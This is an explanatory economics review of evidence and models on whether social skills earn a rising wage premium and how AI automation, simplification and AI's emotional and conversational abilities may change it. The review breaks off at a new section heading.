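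These results need a replication before anyone relies heavily on them, because the college group doesn't match its definition. Kim and Kwon define it as men with at least a bachelor's degree, who make up 22 percent of their 1979 sample and 26 percent of their 1997 sample, but the group supplies about 40 percent of the observations in the wage regressions. In the 1979 cohort, its average cognitive score is only 0.2 standard deviations above that of high school graduates. The group may include many men without a degree, in which case 7.5 log points is not the return for graduates.

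In Finland, a different group gained most: extraverted men who had lower earnings or were on the margin between having a job and not having one. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) linked measures of eight personality traits to tax and education records for half a million men, and estimated returns at ages 36 to 39 between 2001 and 2015. The value of cognitive skill fell and the value of noncognitive skill rose. Extraversion accounted for all of that rise, while the return to conscientiousness stayed flat. Extraverted men also tended to have less education and more work experience. The *Journal of Labor Economics* has accepted the study after peer review, according to *Extroversion has become more valued in the labour market*, an announcement by VATT, the Finnish research institute where Izadi works.

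The Finnish men were older than the Americans, and Finland's wage-setting and schools are different, so both results could be right. The Finnish pattern does match Deming's finding that sociability came to matter more for having full-time work. Swedish evidence also supports a rise, although it shows less about who gained. According to Lochner and colleagues, Edin and colleagues (2022) found a rising return to a measure of teamwork and leadership skills, and a fairly stable return to cognitive skill.

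British data help explain how less-educated workers could benefit even if a survey of young people doesn't show it. *Social Skills and the Individual Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) followed workers with the equivalent of a high school education or less from 2003 to 2018. It compared similar people in different occupations at the same firm. Pay rose faster with years in the job in occupations where social skills mattered more, especially at firms with many highly skilled staff. Workers also left these jobs sooner. Aghion and colleagues suggest that employers can't judge social skill when they hire someone, so they learn about it over time and give raises to workers who have it, while those who lack it leave.

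If that is right, part of the return arrives only after several years with one employer, and comparisons that stop at age 33 will miss some of it. But Aghion and colleagues measured how much social skill each occupation demands, not how much each worker has. Some of the faster pay growth may also reflect which workers stay with their employer. The newer version, *Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026), makes the narrower claim that "a significant fraction" of less-educated workers in social jobs see their pay progress. The UK study shows that social skill can pay without a degree, but neither version tests whether the return was higher at the end of the period than at the start.

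### Leadership and cooperation

O\*NET's four social skills are of different kinds, and employers may not value them equally. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the Multiple Skills in Skill-Biased Technical Change*, objected that researchers who choose which ratings go into an index may, without meaning to, choose the ones that give interesting results. They started from 142 O\*NET ratings and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together across occupations. It produced eight groups, and two of them were social:

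- leadership, which includes scheduling work, building teams, directing subordinates and staffing a unit
- cooperation, which includes concern for others, self-control, tolerance of stress and a preference for working with people

The method makes the cooperation and leadership scores uncorrelated. Psychiatrists score high on cooperation and low on leadership, while clergy score high on leadership and only moderately on cooperation. Both occupations rank as highly social on Deming's index.

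Benzell and colleagues then compared US wages and employment in 2006 and 2016. The figures below are for one extra point on each scale. On the leadership scale, credit analysts score about −2 and supervisors of police officers about +2.

| | Change in median hourly wage, 2006–2016 (standard error) | Change in employment (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | +22 cents (9) | +4.1 log points (1.7) |
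| Cooperation | +3 cents (8) | +6.7 log points (1.8) |

An occupation with average scores gained about 49 cents an hour over the decade after inflation, so the leadership effect is large by comparison. Work that depends on cooperation added jobs without a clear gain in pay. Benzell and colleagues suggest that the supply of workers grew along with demand, as people whose previous jobs had been automated moved into cooperative work. Computers may also have helped leaders more directly. Among occupations that use computers heavily, an extra point of leadership was associated with 37 cents of wage growth, while an extra point of cooperation was associated with none.

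This weakens the claim that social skill in general came to pay more. Deming's index is more closely related to leadership than to cooperation, and it adds almost nothing when Benzell and colleagues include all three measures together. The leadership score also reflects authority over other people, which employers may reward because of the responsibility involved. If managers' pay rose faster than everyone else's for other reasons, such as the growth of large firms, the pay associated with a high leadership score would rise too.

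Deming's evidence on individuals answers part of this objection. In the 1979 survey, socially skilled workers gained more than others from moving into social jobs, and he reports that this holds after accounting for whether the job involves supervising anyone. The factor scores describe occupations, so they can't show whether a kind and patient worker earns more than a colleague in the same job. But they give a reason to doubt that growing demand for caring work raises pay by itself. Before Benzell and colleagues accounted for industry, occupations that depend on cooperation paid less than others with the same scores on the other seven factors.

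### Falling returns to unmeasured skill

Lochner and colleagues present a more general challenge, because they find that the return to skill fell even in social occupations. They don't measure skill at all. They start with the part of a worker's log wage that education, experience and race don't explain, and divide it in two:

unexplained wage = μ·θ + ε

Here *θ* is the worker's unmeasured skill, *μ* is the return to that skill in a given year, and *ε* is everything temporary, such as a lucky bonus or a survey error. One year of data can't separate these, so if unexplained pay gaps widen, the return may have risen or workers' skills may have become more unequal.

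Following the same people for many years can separate changes in the return to skill from changes in skill itself. In an invented example, one group of workers had unusually high earnings in 1980 and another had unusually low earnings. By 1990, luck from 1980 has worn off, and the first group still earns 30 log points more than the second. By 1995, the gap is 20 log points. If the average skill gap between the groups is the same in both years, the return to skill must have fallen by a third. This method relies on the assumption that later gains in skill are unrelated to initial skill. Lochner and colleagues consider this assumption safest for older workers, who invest little in new skills, and they find support for it in repeated cognitive tests of older men.

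They applied the method to American men from 1970 to 2012. The return was stable until the mid-1980s, fell considerably in the late 1980s and 1990s, and then leveled off. Among men who had stayed in one type of occupation, the long-run decline was similar in routine, cognitive and social work. Tax records also show a substantial decline. On this account, unexplained pay gaps grew because differences in skill widened.

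This conflicts with Deming's finding less than it seems to. Unmeasured skill includes everything that makes one worker more productive than another with the same schooling, and the return to all these skills together can fall while the return to one of them rises. In Deming's estimates, which hold education constant, a worker one standard deviation above average in both cognitive and social skill earned 14.4 log points more than an average worker in the 1979 group and 10.2 points more in the 1997 group. The combined return fell because the return to cognitive skill fell by more than the return to social skill rose. Social occupations also employ people for their knowledge, so a falling return to unmeasured skill among doctors or teachers needn't mean a falling return to their social skill.

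Another of their criticisms, which is harder to answer, is that Deming's scores describe people in their youth, while his wages come from their late twenties and early thirties. In between, some people learn much more than others. If outgoing graduates in the 2000s were more likely to get jobs that trained them well, the pay gap between outgoing and shy workers would widen even if employers paid the same as before for any given skill. Deming's result therefore securely shows only that being outgoing when young became a better predictor of pay at around 30.

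### The years after 2012

Deming's data end in 2012 and Kim and Kwon's in 2013. The Finnish rise continues to 2015. Benzell and colleagues' data run to 2016, but most of the wage gain for leadership came in the first few years after 2006. All the employment growth linked to cooperation came before 2010.

The most recent estimate comes from Germany. Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, compared people born between 1987 and 1995 with those born between 1996 and 2003. The younger group turned 17 from 2013 onwards, so nearly all of its working life falls after Deming's period. Both groups filled in a youth questionnaire at 17, which avoids much of the problem with the NLSY. Navarini used more than 150 items to score cognitive skill, social skill and diligence, and related these scores to the hourly wage in a person's first job.

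His model measures the return to sociability both with and without holding education constant. The direct return is the extra pay that a more sociable 17-year-old later earns with the same education. The total return also includes any effect sociability has on pay by leading people into more or less education.

| Return to one standard deviation of social skill (log points) | Born 1987–1995 | Born 1996–2003 | Change |
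|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.2 | 8.7 | +6.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 7.3 | +4.2 |

The direct return rose by about as much for people with low cognitive scores (6.0 points) as for people with high ones (7.1 points), which suggests that the gains were not limited to the highly educated. The return to cognitive skill hardly changed. The return to diligence fell, mainly because diligence did less to help people enter higher education.

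Navarini's main estimate, a rise of 6.5 points, is almost four times the rise Deming found, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. The size of the change depends on how the wage equation is set up. An ordinary wage regression on the 2,219 people with recorded wages shows no clear change in the return to social skill. The estimate is between 0.9 and 4.3 points, depending on the controls, with a standard error of just over 3. A second wage equation, which he estimates separately for each group, puts the rise at about 6.3 points. The 6.5-point estimate comes from a fuller model that also sorts people into two hidden types, which differ in ability that the questionnaire didn't measure. Navarini reports that his main results hold under other versions of the model and of the skill scores.

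The margin of error also looks too narrow. Navarini gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the rise in the direct return, but his standard errors for the two groups are 1.8 and 2.7 points. For two independent samples, these combine to √(1.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.2. With that error, the rise in the direct return is barely distinguishable from zero, and the rise in the total return isn't. First jobs are also a narrow basis for a claim about pay, particularly in the younger group, where many who went to university had not started work. His model corrects for these missing wages only if it includes everything that determines whose wages the survey records.

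One student thesis finds a slightly smaller return to social skill in the 2010s than before, but it deserves very little weight because such a small fall could easily be chance. Even with almost 78,000 wage observations, Deming could only just detect a change of 1.7 log points. The existing cohort studies can't show whether the US return kept rising, leveled off or began to fall between 2012 and ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

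## How could AI change the premium?

AI could raise the return to social skills by taking over the other parts of people's jobs, or lower it by making social tasks easier or doing them itself. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025, revised 2026) makes the most detailed case for a rise. It studies job transformation, in which workers shift their time to a job's remaining tasks when machines take over one of them.

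### Automating part of a job

In this model an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker has to do every task in the bundle that machines don't. Each worker has a separate skill level for each task. The log wage is:

ln(wage) = m + A₁·s₁ + A₂·s₂ + … + e

Here *m* is the same for everyone in an occupation and reflects, among other things, the price of the occupation's output. Each *A* is the share of working time that a task takes, each *s* is the worker's skill at that task, and *e* is chance. The time shares add up to 1, and each is also the return to skill at that task. If client advice takes 30 percent of the week, one more unit of skill at client advice adds 0.3 to the log wage.

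When machines take over a task, its share of working time drops to zero and the shares of the other tasks grow in proportion. Suppose a junior lawyer spends 50% of the week reviewing documents, 30% advising clients and 20% drafting. Once software does the review, advising takes 30/50 = 60% of the week and drafting 20/50 = 40%. The table shows this change for two hypothetical lawyers.

| | Skill at review, advice, drafting | Weighted skill before | Weighted skill after | Change |
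|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review specialist | 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| Client specialist | 0.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

If the occupation term stays the same, the review specialist's pay falls by 29 percent and the client specialist's rises by 35 percent. The review specialist goes from earning 17 percent more than the client specialist to earning 38 percent less. The return to skill at client advice has doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6, although neither lawyer's skills have changed.

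Freund and Mann calculate the change by multiplying the automated task's share of time by the gap between the worker's weighted skill at the remaining tasks and their skill at the automated one. For the client specialist, that is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.2) = 0.30. An occupation's AI exposure therefore indicates how much a worker's pay could change, but whether it rises or falls depends on what that worker is good at.

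The occupation term can offset either change. A rise of 0.34 would restore the review specialist's pay, and a fall of 0.30 would cancel the client specialist's gain. The term rises when software gets cheaper and falls when the price of legal work drops. Consider a job that people used to do alone and software now half does. Under Freund and Mann's formula, software that reviews 10 percent more documents per dollar raises pay by 10 percent if the price of legal work holds. But a 10 percent fall in that price cuts pay by 19 percent, because the software costs as much as before and lawyers' pay absorbs the whole loss. The 2025 version of the model kept these prices fixed to isolate job transformation, while the 2026 version lets them adjust.

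### From one lawyer to the whole labor market

No survey records how good people are at each task in their job, so Freund and Mann infer it from pay and job choices. In their example, software engineers write code, and economists write both code and papers. If someone has held both jobs, their pay as an engineer reveals their coding skill, and their pay as an economist then reveals how well they write. If someone has only been an economist, they probably don't code well enough for engineering to be the better choice. Freund and Mann apply this reasoning to careers in the NLSY79 and look for the distribution of skills that makes the observed wages and job choices most likely.

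They grouped about 19,000 O\*NET task statements into 38 clusters, such as providing customer service and performing clinical procedures. They then had a language model estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time, and compared its estimates with workers' time diaries. Only 2 percent of occupations have a single task that takes more than half the time, so the junior lawyer is close to an extreme case. To estimate what AI could take over, they used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which detailed tasks a language model could fully automate. If a third of the tasks in a cluster were rated fully automatable, they assumed that AI would take over a third of the cluster. Most of the affected work is information processing.

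In Freund and Mann's June 2026 projection, the returns to social skills and skilled manual work rise, while the return to analytical skills falls. Workers in occupations moderately exposed to AI gain on average and those in highly exposed ones lose, but the biggest individual gains and losses are among people who stay in highly exposed jobs. Many of those who stay and lose would not do better by moving, because AI also lowers what they could earn in the occupations they would most likely move to. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, who tend to have more of the analytical skill that loses value.

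When Freund and Mann replace the task shares from before 2000 with those from after 2000, their model produces a rising return to social skills, as Deming found. This gives the model some support, but its estimated correlation between analytical and social skill is 0.10, at the bottom of the range of 0.1 to 0.7 in other studies. If the true correlation is higher, more people are strong in both skills and would gain on one and lose on the other. A simple comparison of sociable and shy workers' pay would then show a smaller rise in the premium, or none.

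Freund and Mann call the projection an "if-then" analysis. It estimates how wages would change if language models automated these tasks and much else stayed the same, but it doesn't predict whether or when that will happen. In the model, workers' skills don't change, the remaining tasks stay as hard as before, and workers spread the freed time proportionally across those tasks.

Some evidence goes against the assumption about freed time. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) reports that roles affected by generative AI kept about the same number of social skills but gained others, particularly administrative skills related to finance, human resources and law, so social skills became a smaller part of these roles. If the junior lawyer's firm filled the free half of the week with checking the software's output, client advice would stay at 0.3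 of the job, and the return to it wouldn't rise.

The firm might also split up the job's tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarizes a model by Garicano, Li and Wu in which this depends on how easily an employer can separate a task from the rest of the job. If the tasks are hard to separate, AI helps the person who does them all. If one can easily be separated, AI takes it over and the remaining job is narrower. A junior lawyer who already knows the clients might get more time with them, but a contract lawyer hired only to review documents has no other work to spend more time on.

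### The human step as a bottleneck

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give another reason why automation can raise pay. In their model, output depends on the quality of each task in a job multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time to do the rest well. Improving those remaining tasks is also worth more if the machine does its own well. They conclude that partial automation can raise labor income, and that when tasks depend on each other, exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

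As an invented example, suppose a legal case is worth $10,000 multiplied by three scores from 0 to 1, for the quality of its review, drafting and client advice. Two lawyers both score 0.8 on review and drafting, but one scores 0.9 on advice and the other 0.8. Their cases are worth $5,760 and $5,120. Software then takes over the review and scores 0.95, and both lawyers use the time saved to raise their drafting scores to 0.9. Their cases are now worth $7,695 and $6,840.

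The better adviser's lead has grown from $640 to $855 but is still 12.5 percent. As in Deming's model, social skill gains value in dollars but not in percentage terms, so a wage regression would show no change in the return to it. In Freund and Mann's model, the percentage gap widens because firms use more machines alongside more productive workers. For example, a lawyer who is good with clients could take on more cases once software handles the documents. The bottleneck argument for a higher premium is therefore strongest where AI lets socially skilled people serve more clients, and weaker where it only lets them serve the same clients better.

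*The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay by Gans, also uses the example of a lawyer who, freed from document review, has more time to understand the client's objectives and test a strategy. Gans was responding to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Moving people into the remaining tasks may be good for pay at first, but not indefinitely. In an illustration in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), total wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then peak and fall while output keeps growing. Wages rise while human labor is the scarce input and fall once too many people are available for the few tasks that still need them.

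### Experience that isn't in the training data

These arguments hold only if people keep doing social tasks while AI takes over others. Wong offers a reason this might happen. He argues that AI learns from records of what people wrote and did, but that some skills, which he calls first-personal, come only from living through situations. His examples include sensing that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not, and the authority of a clinician who has been with many patients as they received bad news.

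In Wong's model, a task's output depends on written knowledge, experience, and how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two count equally, a fully skilled human produces 1 unit, and AI has all the written knowledge but no experience. If knowledge can replace experience fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2), AI produces 0.25 units, so it is the cheaper choice once it costs less than a quarter as much as the human. Wong puts some customer service in this category, because a caller who gets the right answer may not need much empathy. If neither can easily replace the other (an elasticity of 0.5), AI produces nothing, however little it costs. Wong's example is explaining a cancer diagnosis, where the doctor has to understand both the disease and the patient.

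This result depends on AI having exactly zero experience. If it had a tenth of the human's first-personal skill, it would produce 0.18 units in the second case, and under the model's rules it would take over the task if it were cheap enough. Wong would reply that a transcript records what a skilled doctor said and not what the doctor noticed. But AI can compete with people without learning as they do, if patients and clients find its conversations good enough. Whether they do is a question about AI's performance, and we can't answer it from the source of its training data.

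Wong then shows how pay could rise. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on human services, and AI makes the first group ten times cheaper. If people don't switch easily between the two (an elasticity of 0.5), the share of spending on human services rises from 50 to 76 percent. Because each person can attend to only a few others at a time, more spending on the same number of hours raises pay. If people switched easily (an elasticity of 2), the share would fall to 9 percent. Wong assumes that people don't switch easily. Under that assumption, first-personal skill pays more than ordinary cognitive skill in the long run, provided that the tasks left to humans draw on it heavily enough. In his main scenario, the return to knowledge dips and later recovers because doctors still need to know medicine, whereas Freund and Mann project a lasting decline.

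As evidence that the process is already under way, Wong notes that US prices for personal services and education have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than consumer goods prices since 1950. This supports his view of spending better than his view of pay. A haircut can become more expensive simply because barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. For pay in human services to rise faster than other pay, something has to limit how many people can do the work well.

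Wong also describes IKEA, where a chatbot introduced in 2021 was resolving about 47 percent of customer inquiries within two years. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. The case shows that a firm can find other work for people whose tasks AI takes over, but the revenue figure isn't evidence that the retrained workers' pay rose.

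### Deming's forecast

In his 2026 podcast series, Deming reaches a conclusion similar to Wong's but makes a less absolute claim about AI. He argues that technology "reprices" skills, as when farm machinery made physical strength less valuable and literacy more valuable, and that social skills are the next to rise in value. He accepts that AI already does well on tests of reading emotions in faces, but he thinks people have an advantage in getting to know particular individuals, because what someone learns about one colleague helps little with the next.

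Deming's argument doesn't depend on AI being worse than people at social tasks. Under comparative advantage, people still have work even if AI is better at everything, as long as AI's capacity is limited and more valuable on other tasks. Deming notes that Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organization METR, disputes whether this holds if AI is free and can be copied without limit.

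Having work doesn't guarantee good pay. Deming says "nobody knows, including me" whether human work will pay. He expects that if most of a process is automated and one human bottleneck remains, such as trust, judgment or making the sale, the people who are best at it will become much more productive. He adds that this could change if AI also becomes good at social interaction.

He also cites an experiment in which people's skill at leading human teams correlated at 0.81 with their skill at leading AI agents. AI could therefore raise the return to coordination skills by giving more people agents to coordinate. That wouldn't necessarily help people who are good at comforting others, since skill at reading emotions was almost unrelated to managing well in the managers' experiment.

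### When AI makes social tasks easier

Althoff and Reichardt project the opposite of Freund and Mann because they add simplification, in which AI reduces the skill that a task requires. In their model, a worker whose skill is one level below a task's requirement on O\*NET's scale produces 4.3 percent less than one who meets it, and a worker two levels below produces 16 percent less. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the output of the worker who was two levels below rises by 14 percent, while a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing. For example, an assistant that suggests how to explain a treatment would help a poor communicator more than a good one.

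They asked language models how far AI would lower each task's skill requirements, and in their scenario of moderate AI progress, the most common answer was a drop of one level. In that scenario, people with more of any of the five skills they study gain less from AI. The effect is largest for verbal skill, where one extra level at the start of a career reduces the gain by 0.8 percent. Social skill also loses value, while manual and math skills lose the least. These figures measure gains in lifetime welfare, expressed as a permanent pay rise, so they aren't directly comparable with Deming's *b*. Pay can rise even as the return to skill falls, and average wages rise by 28 percent in the same scenario.

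The two projections differ on the effects of automation as well as simplification. Althoff and Reichardt find that without simplification, AI would hardly change relative wages, whereas in Freund and Mann's model automation alone shifts the returns to skills. The results differ because the models describe workers differently. Althoff and Reichardt give each person five broad skills, most of them useful in many tasks, so automating document review does little to change which lawyers are most productive. Freund and Mann allow for specialists who are excellent at one task and poor at another.

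Neither way of measuring workers' skills is clearly better. Freund and Mann infer skills from pay, so they can mistake good connections or a generous employer for skill at a task. Althoff and Reichardt use test scores and questionnaires, but their social score includes self-esteem. They also use only five skills, which may be too few to distinguish a good negotiator from a good listener.

Job advertisements provide some evidence of simplification. Althoff and Reichardt find that since ChatGPT's release, employers have asked for less specialized expertise in the occupations with the most predicted simplification. By early 2026, an occupation with one standard deviation more predicted simplification had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations on their expertise index. However, the index counts professional vocabulary, so it is a poor measure of skill in dealing with people. The skills they expect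 AI to simplify most are time management, writing, judgment and decision making, and critical thinking, none of which is among Deming's four social skills. The case for a falling return is therefore stronger for verbal and analytical skill than for social skill.

### More workers and weaker demand

Even if AI doesn't take over social tasks, it could lower pay in social jobs by displacing other workers into them. Suppose 40 out of every 100 workers have social jobs, and 10 of the others lose their work to AI and move into those jobs. The number of workers in social jobs rises by 25 percent. If spending on their services stays the same and wages remain a constant share of that spending, pay per worker falls by 20 percent. Spending would have to rise by 25 percent to keep pay the same.

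Deming points out that machines took over 99 percent of American farmers' tasks, and that farmers' median household wealth is now $1.6 million. But most families left farming, so the wealth figure describes only those who stayed, and much of their wealth is land.

The amount of crowding depends on how easily people can switch jobs. By default, workers in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, move freely into the tasks that AI can't yet do, which weakens the bottleneck. Licenses and long training slow movement into medicine and law, but a displaced office worker faces much lower barriers to becoming a receptionist or a care aide. Switching would be easier if AI simplified the work. Althoff and Reichardt find that the occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls the most, because more people become able to do the work.

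When more workers enter social occupations, pay there falls, but the return to a person's own social skill doesn't necessarily fall. If the newcomers have weaker social skills, the pay gap between the best workers and the average could widen.

Demand can also grow too little to make up for the time that AI saves. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that the effect on a job depends on how many tasks it involves and how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose software cuts the lawyer's time on a divorce from ten hours to five, and the price halves. The lower price wouldn't lead many more couples to divorce. If the number of cases rose by 10 percent, total hours of legal work would fall by 45 percent. Contract advice for small businesses may be different, since many of them now go without a lawyer. If the time per client also halved there, total hours would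 stay the same if the number of clients doubled.

This seems to contradict Wong's model, in which pay rises because demand responds weakly to price. But in that model, AI makes other things cheaper while an hour of human work produces as much as before, so people spend more of their money on human time. In the divorce example, AI reduces the human time each case needs. A therapist whose sessions still last an hour is closer to Wong's model, while a lawyer whose software prepares most of the file is closer to the divorce example.

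AI could reduce the premium most directly by doing the social task itself. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale economist's argument that in an economy with human-level AI, a skill is worth what it would cost to replicate with computing power. He expects average wages to be higher there, though workers would receive a smaller share of total income. By this argument, the cost of replicating social skills with AI would limit the premium for them. If an AI could conduct a client interview equally well for $5, a good interviewer could charge more than $5 only to clients who want a human.

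### The conditions for a rise or a fall

The mechanisms described by Freund and Mann and by Althoff and Reichardt can be combined. Within a job, the premium for social skills is the share of time spent on social tasks multiplied by how much better a socially skilled person does them than an average person. In the lawyer example, client advice doubles from 30% to 60% of the job, so the premium rises unless AI also cuts the gap between good and average advisers by at least half.

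In other jobs, the premium stays the same if AI narrows the skill gap by the same percentage as the share of working time it takes over, assuming all of that time is non-social. If AI automates 20 percent of working time, for example, the share of time spent on social tasks grows by a quarter, and a 20 percent narrowing of the skill gap cancels the effect on the premium. The premium is so most likely to rise in jobs where AI removes a lot of paperwork but gives little help to poor communicators.

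AI could do some of the social work without reversing this result. If software took over all of the lawyer's document review and half of the client advice, the lawyer would still spend 15 percent of the original week on advice and 20 percent on drafting. Advice would then make up 43 percent of the remaining job, up from 30 percent originally. In Freund and Mann's model, the result depends on AI automating a smaller fraction of the social work than of the job as a whole. It also requires that clients can't buy all their advice from the software. If they could, the price of advice would fall, and so would the lawyer's occupation term.

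Pay in social occupations rises relative to other work if demand for human time grows faster than the number of people able to provide it, and falls if demand grows more slowly. Nurses could therefore gain from an aging population and strict licensing even if AI made a good bedside manner less of an advantage. Call-center workers who are good at calming angry customers could earn a larger premium for that skill and still be paid less than before if many other people applied for the same jobs.

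## Can AI do the social part of the work?

AI now beats the average person on many tests of reading emotions, and its written replies can seem more caring than a doctor's. There is weaker evidence that AI can do social tasks that take longer, such as drawing out what a client hasn't said or getting to know them over several years. Much of the evidence is also dated, because companies have often replaced a model by the time researchers publish their tests of it.

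### Reading emotions

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five written tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. One question asks what a worker is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves (the answer is relief). Others ask how best to handle a colleague who is upset. The models averaged 81 percent, against 56 percent for people. The human scores came from students, university staff and online workers, so the result doesn't show that AI beats an experienced nurse. The models may also have seen some of the tests in training, since several are available online.

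AI also does well with images of faces. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which ChatGPT-4o scored higher than people on the eyes test, which Weidmann and Deming had used to predict who makes a good teammate. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models with psychology experts on 2,500 computer-generated faces, each rated by four experts for 40 emotions. It reports that reading a model's ratings from the text it writes understates its ability, sometimes by enough to put it below the experts' level of agreement instead of above it.

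In their own experiment, Piterman and colleagues tested three Gemini models, which Google has since replaced, on recordings of gestures and voices. The table shows Pro 2, the most accurate of the three on gestures, alongside the written tests.

| Test | AI, percent correct | People, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five written tests (average of six models) | 81 | 56 |
| Gestures, all emotions | 71 | 77 |
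| Gestures, positive emotions | 85 | 76 |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 59 | 77 |
| Tone of voice | 47 | 45 |

The gap in tone of voice could be due to chance, but the gap in negative gestures is large. None of the three models ever recognized hurt from a gesture, and they often mistook it for surprise or unfriendliness. That mistake would matter more to a clinic than a high average score, because a clinic most needs to notice patients in distress.

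People also hide what they feel, and language models often miss these hidden emotions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 questions in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60 percent of openly expressed emotions but only 32 percent of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38 percent of the hidden ones. In one question, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction or aversion. The paper doesn't report how well people did on these questions, and such fine distinctions may be hard for people too.

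### Responding with empathy

A model that recognizes emotions well may not respond well to them. Lv and colleagues also ranked the models by comparing their conversations in pairs. In English, GPT-5 came second on the questions with right answers but eighth of nine in conversation, while Kimi-k2, a Chinese model, came sixth on the questions and first in conversation. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.3 in each language, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with so few models.

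One user described preparing an anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, another Chinese model, described the hurt that the user had not expressed. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the user's feelings and then offered a list of solutions. Lv and colleagues attribute such differences to how companies train their models rather than to the models' size. If they are right, companies can probably train warmer models, and a cold manner is not a lasting limit on AI.

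The best-known comparison with clinicians, a study cited by Schlegel and colleagues, is already old. It used patients' medical questions from an online forum, and ChatGPT 3.5's answers received higher ratings than physicians' answers for both quality and empathy. This is good evidence that AI can write a considerate reply to a stranger, but weaker evidence about how it would do in a consultation, where a doctor can see that a patient looks frightened and can return to a question the patient avoided. Doctors may also take less care over tone when answering strangers online than with their own patients.

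### Asking for clarification

Someone who asks whether they can sue their landlord usually leaves out facts that decide the answer, such as where they live and what the lease says, and a good lawyer asks about them. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined how often AI does this in logs from two services that ran on OpenAI models. The AI asked for or offered clarification in 2 percent of its turns, and users did so in 6 percent of theirs. Users asked follow-up questions almost 16 times as often as the AI did.

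Deming cites these figures as evidence of a human advantage, but they compare AI assistants with their users, who have a different role in the conversation. Shaikh and colleagues also analyzed conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those human assistants clarified in 2 percent of turns, as the AI assistants did. The difference in roles explains less of the gap in follow-up questions, since users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

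Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with AI, compared with 3 percent with a human assistant. This is stronger evidence of a problem, although the tasks differed, so the true gap may be smaller. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one of the AI logs, users corrected or rephrased something in 12 percent of opening turns, but in 30 percent of turns that followed an earlier correction.

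AI models seem able to notice when a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The answer to "Who was the president?", for example, depends on the year. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear questions. When the researchers simply asked the questions, no model sought clarification more than about 5 percent of the time.

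Su and Cardie attribute AI's reluctance to ask questions to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. That would make it easier to change than a missing ability. Shaikh and colleagues built a tool that predicts when a request will cause trouble and prompts the model to ask a question first. It raised a small model's score to 54 percent on their test of when to ask and when to answer, while the unaided models averaged 23 percent. Newer products already ask more questions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. AI's reluctance to ask may not last, so professionals can't rely on it.

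### Leading a team

The research behind Deming's figure of 0.81 is about people leading AI, so it doesn't show whether AI could lead people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents. Each leader had three followers, and the team had to solve puzzles such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. The clues were spread among the members, so the leader had to draw them out in conversation and then judge how likely each answer was. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the puzzles, compared with 10 percent for those one standard deviation below.

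People who led humans well also led AI agents well. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in each measure. Controlling for leaders' own puzzle skill, fluid intelligence and typing speed lowered the corrected figure to 0.69, so some of the link reflects ability at the puzzles themselves. That is still high, but both halves of the experiment used the same kind of puzzle, and skill at directing AI on other work might be less closely related to skill at leading people.

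Leaders who were good at reading emotions did better with human teams, with a correlation of 0.45. The same relationship was close to zero in the earlier experiment on managers, most likely because those managers mainly had to assign people to problems, whereas these leaders depended on what others told them. Taking a medical history or interviewing a client is more like the leaders' puzzle, since the other person has the missing facts. Social perceptiveness may therefore matter more in client work than the managers' experiment suggested.

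The experiment also shows which social skills could lose value as AI agents replace colleagues. Good leaders asked more questions with both human and AI teams, but expressing positive emotion was associated with better results only in human teams. A worker who moves from supervising people to supervising AI agents can still use their skill at asking questions, but may have less use for their skill at encouraging others.

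### Sharing the skills of the best workers

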